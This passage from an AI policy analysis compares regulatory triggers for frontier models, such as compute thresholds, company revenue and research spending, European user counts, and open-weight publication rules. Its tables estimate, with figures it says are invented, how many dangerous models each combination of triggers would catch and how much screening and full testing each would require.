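Comparing these triggers requires assumptions about who owns each of the four example models. Suppose two large companies each earn more than $500 million a year from AI, spend more than $1 billion a year on research, and have over 10,000 business users in Europe for each model they offer. One sells access to the large compute-optimal model and the other to the efficient frontier model. A small firm publishes the overtrained model.

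Either the first large company trains the distilled student and sells access to it alongside its teacher, or an unrelated small firm trains it on text bought from that company and publishes the student. As before, every model except the overtrained one can give serious help with a cyberattack.

| Trigger | Large compute-optimal model | Overtrained model | Student, large company | Student, small firm | Efficient frontier model |
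|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Misses | Rightly leaves out | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| $1 billion a year in research, all the company's models | Catches | Rightly leaves out | Catches | Misses | Catches |
| Anthropic's June proposal | Catches | Rightly leaves out | In the risk report | Misses | Catches |
| 10,000 European business users | Catches | Rightly leaves out | Catches | Misses | Catches |
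| Any publication of weights | Misses | Covers needlessly | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| Publication above 10^23 FLOP, then tests | Misses | Tests, then releases | Misses | Catches unless the screen fails | Misses |

The company trigger covers closed models from large developers, and the release trigger covers open models from anyone within the law's jurisdiction. A trigger based on user numbers adds nothing for these particular models, because the large companies already meet the spending test. It would matter if the small firm kept its student model closed and sold access to thousands of businesses.

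### Three combinations

A simple combination would cover models above 10^25 FLOP from large companies, much as Anthropic suggests but without the wider risk report. The regulator would need to know only each run's compute and the company's size. A second combination could also require large companies to screen their smaller models, which would mean keeping a list of those models and deciding which subsidiaries belong to which company. The third and widest would also require open models above 10^23 FLOP from all other developers to be tested before publication.

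A rough calculation shows how much testing each step requires. Suppose that in one year, large companies release 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and 100 smaller ones, and other developers publish 200 models above 10^23 FLOP. Ten models in each group are dangerous. The regulator runs full tests on all 30 of the largest models. It screens the rest with the automated screen from the earlier example, which flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones, and runs full tests on the flagged models. These numbers are again invented, and the calculation assumes that full tests are always correct.

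| Combination | Automated screens | Full tests | Harmless models tested in full | Dangerous models found, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company and 10^25 FLOP | 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| The same, plus the company's smaller models | 100 | 48 | 29 | 19 |
| The same, plus other developers' open models | 300 | 76 | 48 | 28 |

Screening large companies' smaller models finds nine more dangerous models and requires 18 more full tests. Adding open models from other developers finds another nine but requires 28 more full tests, because a larger share of those models are harmless. The 300 screens cost $900,000 at $3,000 each, and the experts' time for 76 full tests would probably cost much more.

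Company-wide screening is also simpler to administer than the release rule. A regulator would deal with perhaps ten companies that already have safety teams and lawyers. The release rule would involve many small developers and require definitions of publication and minor modification. It would also need a service that could screen models within a few weeks. If the service fell behind, harmless models would be delayed along with dangerous ones.
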